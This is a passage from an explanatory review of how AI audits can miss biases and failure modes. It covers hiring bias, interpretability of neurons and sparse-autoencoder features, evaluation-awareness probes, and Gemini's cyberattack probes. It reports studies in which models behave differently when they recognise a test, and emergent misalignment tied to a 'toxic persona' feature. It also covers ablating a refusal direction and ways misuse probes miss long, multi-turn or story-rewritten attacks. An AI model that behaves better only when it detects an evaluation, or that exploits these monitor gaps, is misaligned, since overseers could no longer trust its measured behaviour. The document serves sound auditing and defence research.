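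In one example, the model evaluated the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Its response for Williams described the skills from a military and government career as transferable and recommended an interview. Its response for Baker gave the same career as a reason he might fall short of the top tier. Either argument would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) followed this up with an automated search for biases on Karvonen and Marks's résumé data. A language model proposed cues that might matter, edited the résumés to add or remove each one, and checked whether decisions changed. Of the seven models tested, five favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names or similar cues, by roughly 3 to 5 points, usually without giving this as a reason. A cue counted as unmentioned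 if the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the decisions that changed.

Arcuschin and colleagues think their gaps are smaller than the original ones because their models reasoned before answering, an explanation that fits the earlier results. They also call their figures lower bounds, since strict statistical tests discard borderline effects. This is true of the number of cues they found, but the effect sizes may not be lower bounds, because keeping only the effects that pass a strict test tends to overstate their size.

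Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one cue related to race in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant, so a mention doesn't show whether the model used it.

### Moving activations to the midpoint

Since instructions in the prompt had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the influence of race and gender from the activations. This requires access to a model's internals, so they used the four open models. For race, the method works as follows:

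1. Run the model on short synthetic scenarios, such as one-paragraph hiring or credit decisions, about White and Black people. At each layer, average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation. Rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
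4. While the model reads a real résumé, replace every activation v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Suppose the group averages lie at 5 and 3 along u, so their midpoint b is 4. An activation at 4.8 moves back by 0.8 and one at 3.1 moves forward by 0.9, so both end up at 4. The parts perpendicular to u don't change. The method also corrects for gender at the same time, so the result is exact only if u and the gender direction are perpendicular. Setting the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint badly damaged the Gemma-3 models in early trials.

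The table shows the racial gaps before and after the intervention, with Meta's details in the prompt.

| Model | Names, before | Names, after | Colleges, before | Colleges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 7.6 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 7.6 | −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 0.3 |

These figures are averages over the four instructions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. After the intervention, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another.

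In Gemma-3 12B, the intervention closed the gap between the groups but also raised both acceptance rates, from 48 per cent for White applicants and 59 per cent for Black applicants to 67 per cent for both. Equalising the two groups doesn't explain why both rates rose, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. The same model lost 3.7 points on MMLU, while the others lost 0.1 to 1.1.

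The intervention's success shows that simplified data can be useful. The synthetic scenarios were at least as artificial as the simple hiring test, yet the directions found on them worked on real résumés in long prompts, even when the cue for race was the college, which the scenarios had not used to signal race. Researchers can find a direction in simplified data as long as the model represents race in a similar way in both settings, but to measure how much race affects decisions, they need the setting in which the model acts on it.

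This won't hold for every representation, and some probes trained on tidy text fail on real traffic. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan, who erased race-related activations in two smaller models and found that the benefit carried over poorly between prompt templates.

They also looked inside models that pass the simple test for signs of bias that would appear in the realistic setting. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by their estimated effect on the choice between "Yes" and "No". Models with more features related to race or gender near the top seemed to show larger gaps in the realistic setting. If this pattern holds up, the simple prompt could still help auditors find bias. But the researchers tested few models, had many ways to run the analysis, and warn that the pattern may not be real.

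### Smaller gaps and newer models

Other studies have found much smaller gaps. Karvonen and Marks cite a study by An and colleagues (2025) that found differences of 1 to 2 per cent when the prompt included job descriptions and locations. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a GPT model in that study scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women but lower ones to Black men. The racial result therefore differs in direction as well as size. Scores and interview decisions are hard to compare, though, because a small difference in score can change many decisions if applicants cluster near the cut-off.

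*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 6,000 real job postings, with 24,024 pairs of applicants per model. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by 2.12 points (95 per cent interval 1.82 to 2.43). Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

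The prompts in that study included the company's name and location, so these details alone are probably not enough to produce a gap of 10 points. The culture text, the instructions against bias, the longer résumés and the choice of models remain possible reasons for the difference.

The newest models in these studies look even more neutral on short prompts. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. The gap in shortlisting between Black and White applicants was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The models shortlisted 56 per cent of applicants, so the gap wasn't small because they accepted nearly everyone. But neither this study nor the one by Gao and colleagues added culture text or a strict selection rule, so it is still unknown whether newer models would also look neutral in the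 more realistic test.

One reason for doubt is that models may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of an application that differed only in the name, the models always declared a tie. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. But they also declared a tie whenever the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference.

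In a donation task in *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models in a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in their answers, which is more direct evidence that recognising a test changes how models respond. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for results that vary with the prompt: typical bias tests differ from the other text that models see in training, so models may respond to them differently without recognising a test. Either explanation could account for the clean results on Karvonen and Marks's simple prompt, but neither paper tested that prompt.

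The choice of output can matter as much as the prompt, and an audit that measured only interview rates could miss a disadvantage in pay. Keita and colleagues had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each completed with different identities. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1 to 3 per cent, whereas recent models favour women in most interview tests. The male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" against "empathetic". When the researchers kept the wording the same, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

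### Programming interfaces and consumer products

Auditors usually send prompts to a model through its programming interface (API), but most people use a chat product, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and settings. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent the same prompts from nine benchmarks to both within seconds of each other and repeated each prompt five times.

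Scores were on average 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chat product (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 5.6). On BBQ, a test of social bias, the difference was 2.2 points (1.3 to 3.1), but it varied by model. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8 against 91.5 per cent) but lower in the chat product (90.8 against 93.9). The largest difference was on a test of whether models side with whoever is telling the story, in which a higher score means less flattery. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6 per cent on it through the API and 44.2 per cent in the chat product.

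Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat product's behaviour by adding publicly circulated versions of the companies' hidden instructions, but the average size of the gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. This average is larger than 3.4 because it ignores the direction of each difference, and it covers only five systems. Changing the sampling settings didn't help either. The companies don't reveal exactly which model the chat product uses, so some of the gap may come from a difference in models.

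The direction of the difference can vary with the behaviour and the model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports on 56 long conversations in which a simulated user expressed delusions or conspiracy theories. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and encouragement of delusions, through the API as in the chat product. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and went the other way. The same API model also behaved very differently in tests two months apart, so a comparison between interfaces can mislead if the tests run at different times.

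Two other comparisons point to differences that an accuracy score would miss. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), seven models gave less hostile answers to personality questionnaires through the API. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that the two routes produced different wording and explanations even when the chosen answer was the same.

None of these studies measured hiring gaps. The chat product is the right comparison for a manager who pastes résumés into ChatGPT, but recruitment software may well call the API with its own instructions and tools. Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear change in the racial gap when models submitted their decisions through a software function instead of text. Other behaviour may be less stable. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026)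 found that refusal can work differently when requests arrive through tools rather than chat.

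## The text used to study neurons, learned features and probes

In the hiring tests, the text around a résumé changed how strongly models responded to a name. The choice of text also affects what researchers find inside a model, because they learn what a neuron, a learned feature or a probe responds to by running text through the model. They often choose text that is easy to handle, such as a standard dataset, the openings of encyclopaedia articles or a set of short prompts. If the deployed model receives different text, they may mislabel a component or overlook one that matters.

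### One neuron with three meanings

To label a neuron, researchers commonly sort a large set of sentences by how strongly each one activates it, then read the top few. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model from 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Out of 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer asked what a song meant. But when the researchers ran the same model on sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones opened with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In a sample of novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. An auditor who had used only the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron had a clear label.

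To see how common this is, the researchers read lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list held top sentences or random ones. Two readers both found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists for neurons, but in only 4 of 29 lists of random sentences. They also both found a pattern in 27 of 33 lists for random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. An arbitrary mixture is unlikely to stand for a concept, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is weak evidence that a neuron does. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. That average is rough because only five of the neuron lists came from Quora, so at most five neurons had lists from all four datasets.

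The patterns come from the way BERT arranges sentences. It turns each one into a point in a 768-dimensional space, with one dimension per neuron, and sentences on similar subjects lie close together. Sorting sentences by a neuron's activation picks out the points furthest in one direction. Those points are often neighbours, so they tend to share a subject whatever the neuron does. Suppose song questions score 5 on a neuron, and all other Quora questions score between 0 and 4 regardless of subject. The top ten will all be about songs, even though activation is unrelated to subject over the rest of the range. Wikipedia sentences occupy a different part of the space, so a different group lies furthest out.

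The top ten is also an unrepresentative sample. It contains only about 0.006 per cent of the Quora questions and overrepresents outliers. The 1 per cent of questions furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. Outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted when the researchers excluded the most distant 10 per cent of questions.

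A better test uses the whole range of activation. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each dataset into fifths by activation and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron–word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed one in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning, but most trends found in one dataset didn't hold in the others. The study covers one old model and mainly its last layer, so it doesn't show that neurons in current models lack stable meanings.

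### How text shapes learned features

Sparse autoencoders learn their own directions instead of using single neurons, and they learn them from text. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, describe a common version, called TopK:

1. Run the model over a large body of text and record the activation x at each token (a word or part of a word).
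2. Use an encoder to give every feature a score for that activation. Keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero.
3. Rebuild the activation by adding up the directions of the kept features, each multiplied by its score. Call the result x̂.
4. Adjust the encoder and the directions to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over all the tokens.

The choice of text matters because the last step averages the error over tokens. Suppose a direction appears with strength s on a fraction p of the tokens. If it doesn't overlap with other directions, learning a feature for it reduces the average error by p × s². An autoencoder with a limited number of features will tend to learn the directions that reduce the average error the most.

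Suppose a model has a direction for refusing harmful requests, with a strength of 10. In web text, it might appear on one token in 100,000, so a feature for it would save 0.001. A direction for line breaks in chemistry articles, with a strength of 2, might appear on one token in 1,000. A feature for it would save 0.004, so this direction is more likely to get one. In chat data, the refusal direction might appear on one token in 1,000, and a feature for it would save 0.1.

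Researchers found a difference of this kind when they trained two sparse autoencoders on the activations of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used text from the Pile, a large collection that includes web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers put both kinds of text in the model's chat format, so a lack of chat markers can't explain the difference.

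The researchers then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction, which is the average activation at the end of harmful instructions minus the average at the end of harmless ones. It took more than 32 features learned from the Pile to do better than a single feature learned from chats. The usual quality measures gave little warning of this:

| Autoencoder's training text | Test text | Variance explained | Features active per token |
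|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 81.2% | 57 |
| Pile | Chats | 75.4% | 75 |
| Chats | Pile | 74.2% | 71 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 63 |

The features also differed in how easy they were to interpret. The chat-trained feature most involved in refusal fired on the markers at the end of harmful requests. The top Pile-trained feature often fired at the end of the chatbot's own replies, and the next one on line breaks, often in chemistry text. An auditor with only the Pile-trained features could easily have missed what the model was responding to. In a further test on 100 harmful instructions, the researchers took the feature direction closest to refusal from each set and removed it from the model's activations. Removing the chat-trained direction was better at stopping refusals than removing the Pile-trained one, and slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

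The researchers also trained autoencoders on the base model, the version without chat training. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on Pile text. For this task, the text mattered more than the version of the model. But the researchers used one small model and trained only one autoencoder for each combination of text and model version, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

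### Differences between training runs

The features an autoencoder learns depend heavily on its random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only those values. They matched each feature in one run with its closest counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. Only 42 per cent of features were shared in Pythia-160M and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

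This is the noise level for any comparison between training texts. If a chat-trained autoencoder has a feature that a web-trained one lacks, the difference in text may not be the cause, because most features in the Llama runs had no counterpart even when the text was identical. The noise also depends on the set-up. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with longer training and with an older design that penalises the total strength of the features, and less overlap in autoencoders with more features.

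The refusal experiment is less vulnerable to this problem than a feature-by-feature comparison, because it measured how well several features together rebuild a known direction. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 96 runs and found that individual unstable features rarely recur, but that groups of them span much the same space each time. The comparison with a *single* chat feature is more vulnerable. The gap of more than 32 features to one seems too large to be luck alone, but confirming it would take several runs on each kind of text.

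Some of the disagreement between runs comes from the cut-off in the TopK design. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) took maps of how features affect one another in one run and transferred them to another. Much of each map was lost when the second run kept only its own selected features, and the lost part lay on features just below the cut-off. Li also found that in 74 to 89 per cent of cases, switching off one feature changed which features the next layer's autoencoder selected. A feature with a value of zero may therefore have narrowly missed selection, so the zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the cue.

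Researchers usually inspect the features with the largest effect on the output, but these can be the least repeatable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features. They trace this to a few tokens with enormous activations, which many researchers remove before training.

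### Dropped tokens and shortened texts

Enormous activations often occur at the first token of a text. In the models Delisle and Tan studied, they caused a single direction to account for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers. An autoencoder can build that direction from many different combinations of features, so each training run learns a different one. These features then look important because removing one upsets the balance among the rest. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 features recurred across runs in the affected models. The share of all features that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 per cent, so most of the ordinary disagreement between runs has some other cause.

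The dominant direction also distorts the usual quality score, the share of variance explained. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the variance, yet left 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Variance outside that direction is about 0.1 per cent of the total, so leaving a third of it unexplained lowers the score by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

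Researchers therefore have good reasons to drop special tokens. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, excluded activations from start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens. How well this works depends on the model. Excluding the first position reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the dominant direction still accounted for 99.7 per cent.

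Dropping the start marker probably loses little information about what a text says. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains how tokens with enormous activations become attention sinks, which later tokens attend to heavily. A normalisation step turns these tokens into nearly identical vectors, so an auditor who leaves them out loses few cues about content, but does lose part of the mechanism that directs attention.

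By the marker at the end of a user's turn in a chat, the model has processed the whole request and is about to answer. The best refusal feature in the Qwen experiment fired mainly at such markers. *Gemma Scope*'s rule doesn't mention them, but a researcher who removed every marker as irrelevant would lose the activations where refusal was easiest to see.

Shortening texts removes other evidence. Muchane and colleagues trained on only the first 256 tokens of each Wikipedia article. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes the same limit for web text, and also discards every text shorter than 256 tokens. An autoencoder trained this way never receives an activation that depends on an instruction thousands of tokens earlier, or on the tenth turn of a conversation. The minimum length also excludes short messages, which are common in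 chats. Features learned from the openings of long texts may still work on other text, but researchers need to test them on the inputs the deployed model receives.

### Web-text features that work on chats

OpenAI researchers showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) that features learned from ordinary text can be very useful on chats. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on a small dataset of wrong advice in one narrow area, such as car maintenance, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find out what had changed, they used an autoencoder that had learned from GPT-4o's pretraining text in stretches of up to 1,024 tokens, and applied it to chats.

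The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. The researchers ranked them by how much their activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations, one at a time. Ten features controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining text. Adding its direction made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

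The same feature detected jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character without limits. It distinguished these prompts from harmless instructions with an AUC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with one of 0.93. The first figure may be slightly inflated because it uses the highest activation anywhere in a prompt, and longer prompts have more chances of a high value. Jailbreaks that describe a character in detail are probably longer than ordinary instructions, but the researchers don't report a comparison matched for length.

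The feature's activation also rose when as little as 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the researchers' ordinary test for malicious answers still scored zero. But the feature was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written answers, even though some of those models gave a mix of harmful and incoherent replies. The researchers think this behaviour is a separate effect.

Several differences could explain why pretraining text worked here and did poorly for refusal in Qwen. OpenAI's autoencoder had 64 times as many features and was trained on 340 times as many tokens, so it could learn rarer directions. Unpleasant characters are also common in fiction and news, whereas a harmful instruction followed by a refusal is rare outside chats. Finally, the OpenAI researchers looked for any feature that controlled the behaviour, while the researchers studying Qwen tried to rebuild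 one particular direction.

The OpenAI researchers call their case relatively straightforward to audit, since they already knew about the bad behaviour and had prompts that produced it. When they measured how features had changed, they left out the system message, which contains the developer's instructions at the start of a chat. A feature that fired only on the system message would not have appeared on their list.

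Other results fall between these two cases. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features in Gemma 2 that identify answerable questions still do so in new kinds of text. The features' performance ranged from almost random to better than that of probes trained directly on the activations, so an auditor can't tell from the training text alone whether a feature will work elsewhere.

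### A probe that learned what tests look like

A probe can learn its own shortcut from its labelled training examples. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found this in probes meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions, labelled as tests, and ordinary chat messages, labelled as real use. But benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, so a probe can succeed by detecting the layout.

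Devbunova separated the two with a crossed design:

- **Tests in benchmark format:** questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks.
- **Real use in casual format:** opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with users.
- **Real use in benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.
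- **Tests in casual format:** opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, as a stand-in for conversational tests.

The ShareGPT messages were typically less than half as long as the benchmark questions, so Devbunova selected 1,076 messages whose lengths matched. The probes used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt. Devbunova trained one probe only on benchmark questions and casual user messages, as is usual, and the other on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests at layer 24.

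| Training | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Crossed | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

For the usual probe, changing the format of user messages raised the share labelled as tests by 94.5 points. Changing from real use to tests while keeping the benchmark format raised it by only 4.3 points. Rewriting user messages in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the large increase came from the layout rather than the tone. Results were similar at every layer reported.

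A cleaning step changed the size of the effect. Some of DeepSeek's rewrites included answers, which real benchmark questions don't have. Before Devbunova removed the answers, the usual probe labelled only 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. Removing them was reasonable because they were accidents of the rewriting, but the change shows how much a small artefact in the prepared text can affect a probe.

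The fall to 7.2 per cent is less conclusive than it looks. The crossed probe was trained on 80 per cent of the pooled data and tested on the remaining 20 per cent, so its training data included rewritten messages like those in its test, while the usual probe's training data had none. The crossed probe could also have learned to recognise sources. For example, every rewritten message came from DeepSeek, and none of the benchmark questions did. Length could have helped too, because the MuTual lines were shorter than the other prompts.

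Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests, and neither probe labelled any of them as a test. If the crossed probe had learned a general concept of being tested, it should have flagged at least some of them, unless the model itself doesn't represent these prompts as tests. Crossed training evidently stopped the probe from relying on layout alone, but the probe may now rely on a different shortcut.

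The labels are open to question. Devbunova counts a rewritten message as real use because a user wrote the original, but the model has no access to that history. A multiple-choice question with no context does look like a test, and the model may represent it as one. The result therefore shows that the usual probe can't distinguish test-like formatting from other signs of a test. It doesn't show that the model fails to recognise tests, nor does Devbunova claim this. The study also covers only one model and linear probes, and its dialogue dataset only roughly approximates real conversational tests.

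### Probes built from matched pairs

Matched pairs of prompts keep the format shortcut out of a probe's training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe from 16 such pairs in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other, then averaged the differences over the pairs to get a direction. Both prompts in a pair have the same layout, so the subtraction largely cancels out its effect.

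The researchers tested the direction on six models from four families by measuring how well it separated real chats from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, every model had an AUC above 0.7. This is well short of perfect, and picking the best of many layers inflates the score. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUC fell below 0.5, meaning the direction tended to rank real chats as more test-like than the benchmark questions.

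The test data still had part of the format problem, because real chats and MASK questions differ in more than whether someone is testing the model. A direction that is partly sensitive to style could still separate them. Running the matched-pair probe on Devbunova's four groups would be a better check. Another weakness is that the pairs tell the model outright who it is talking to. Like the two prompts in a circuit study, the pairs isolate whatever differs between them, which may be the model's response to an explicit statement instead of its own suspicion that it is being tested.

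Heidari and colleagues do provide evidence that the direction affects behaviour. When they pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side, models mentioned being tested more often, and the average score for such mentions rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, depending on the model. Without this intervention, however, a prompt's position along the direction barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, and for most models it predicted this no better than its position along a random direction did.

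### Short training prompts and very long inputs

Google DeepMind researchers met a similar problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes suit this job because the model computes the activations anyway, so checking every prompt takes very little extra computation. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and some conversations with several turns, because the activations for long inputs took a lot of memory and computation to store and process. But users can send much longer inputs, including whole code repositories.

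The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is

(20 × 10 − 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.2

and a probe with a cut-off of zero catches it. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −1, and the same probe misses it. Taking the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens gives 10 in both cases.

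The table shows error rates for several probe designs and, in the last row, for a language model that reads the prompt and classifies it. Attention probes take a weighted average over tokens and learn which tokens to weight most. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve the program's score. Here it tried about 2,500 probe designs.

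| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Peak of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention in sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
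| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

The ordinary attention probe was only 1.4 points worse than the sliding-window version on short attacks, but 85 points worse on long ones. An audit with short prompts would therefore have found little difference between the two. According to one passage of the paper, attention probes flag too many long inputs, but in the results the ordinary probe flagged no harmless long inputs and missed most of the attacks.

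The overall score also hides the failure. It gives false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, which is sensible when attacks are rare. The attention probe missed seven in eight long attacks, but its error by this score was 3.53 per cent, slightly better than the 3.71 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model.

Using an input's peak score instead of its average makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs, because there are more chances for a high score. If a harmless ten-token window has a one in ten million chance of crossing the cut-off, an input with 900,000 windows has about a 9 per cent chance of a false alarm. One design that used the highest single-token scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of harmless long inputs. The sliding windows worked better, probably because a single odd token has less influence on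 a ten-token average.

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The sliding-window and AlphaEvolve designs came close to the same overall error when trained only on short prompts, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. But the researchers made the study's long inputs artificially, by placing a request before, after or between blocks of code, which leaves the harmful part in one piece. A ten-token window might have more trouble catching an attack spread thinly over a long input.

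Multi-turn conversations remained difficult for the probes. The sliding-window probe missed 26 per cent of attacks that began innocently and became harmful over several turns. The moving-average probe missed only 5 per cent, but it flagged three-quarters of harmless conversations about security. The training data included conversations, though not long inputs, so a lack of examples can't fully explain these errors. The researchers had made the harmless training conversations by joining single exchanges, which may not have taught the probes to handle conversations that develop gradually.

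Attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories were even harder to detect. The sliding-window probe missed 42 per cent of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21 per cent. Using the probe for most prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the roughly 8 per cent on which the probe was least certain gave a lower overall error than either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. However, if a probe is confidently wrong about a kind of input missing from its training text, the prompt isn't passed to the second model and the error goes uncorrected.

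## How to run an audit that keeps the cues in

Testing Google DeepMind's attention probe only on short prompts would have missed its failure on long ones, just as auditing a skin classifier only on cropped photographs misses its reliance on ink. Auditors can guard against both mistakes by testing the preprocessing along with the model. One procedure has seven steps:

1. Record what the deployed model receives, and compare it with the audit's input for the same raw cases.
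2. Sample cases from real use, add extra cases from rare conditions, and log every exclusion with its reason.
3. Explain the unmodified input first and the cleaned one second, and map both sets of scores back to the raw input.
4. Remove suspected cues from some raw inputs, insert them into others, and run the results through both pipelines.
5. Run the model on whatever the cleaning discarded.
6. Plant a known cue in a test copy of the model to check that the explanation method can find it.
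7. Report the results for both pipelines.

Comparing the inputs early on gives the auditor a list of cues to remove and insert later, and the exclusion log lists the discarded cases to run. An auditor with little time may want to start with the planted cue, which doesn't depend on the other steps. If a method can't find a cue known to be present, there is no point in using it to explain hundreds of images.

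### Comparing the two inputs

The auditor sends the same raw files through both pipelines and saves each input just before it enters the model. For an image model, the saved input is the final grid of pixels, after any automatic resizing by a software library. For a language model, it is the complete text, including the system prompt and tool definitions, since added company details can change how a model responds to applicants' names. Any difference between the two saved inputs could be hiding a cue.

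Comparing averages from two separate sets of cases is not enough, because similar changes in the data can have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, or because a failed database join fills in zeros for customers who are as active as ever. The records may look alike, but only the first change makes cancellations more likely.

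Leest and colleagues simulated both changes and tried to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of performance from 0 to 1, without new labels. The table gives the average error of three estimates.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Assuming the customers changed | Assuming the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' activity | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
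| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The second and third estimates were each accurate only when its own assumption was right. When both things changed, assuming no change worked better than either. An auditor who compares cleaned images from one hospital with live traffic from another has a similar problem, because both the patients and the preprocessing differ. Running the same raw files through both pipelines rules out differences between patients as an explanation.

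The size of a difference doesn't show how much it matters. Leest and colleagues point out that losing a whole group of columns may do little harm, while slightly outdated values in another column may do a lot. So the auditor should also compare the model's outputs, rank the cases by how much the score changes between pipelines, and inspect those at the top. In the hypothetical skin clinic, marked photographs would top this list, with a score change of 0.4, even if the auditor hadn't suspected ink beforehand.

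### Sampling and exclusions

Sampling at random from real use keeps the auditor's preferences from affecting which cues appear. But finding a cue that appears in 1.5 per cent of cases takes about 200 random examples, so the auditor should also add cases from rare conditions, such as an unusual camera, a small clinic or a very long prompt.

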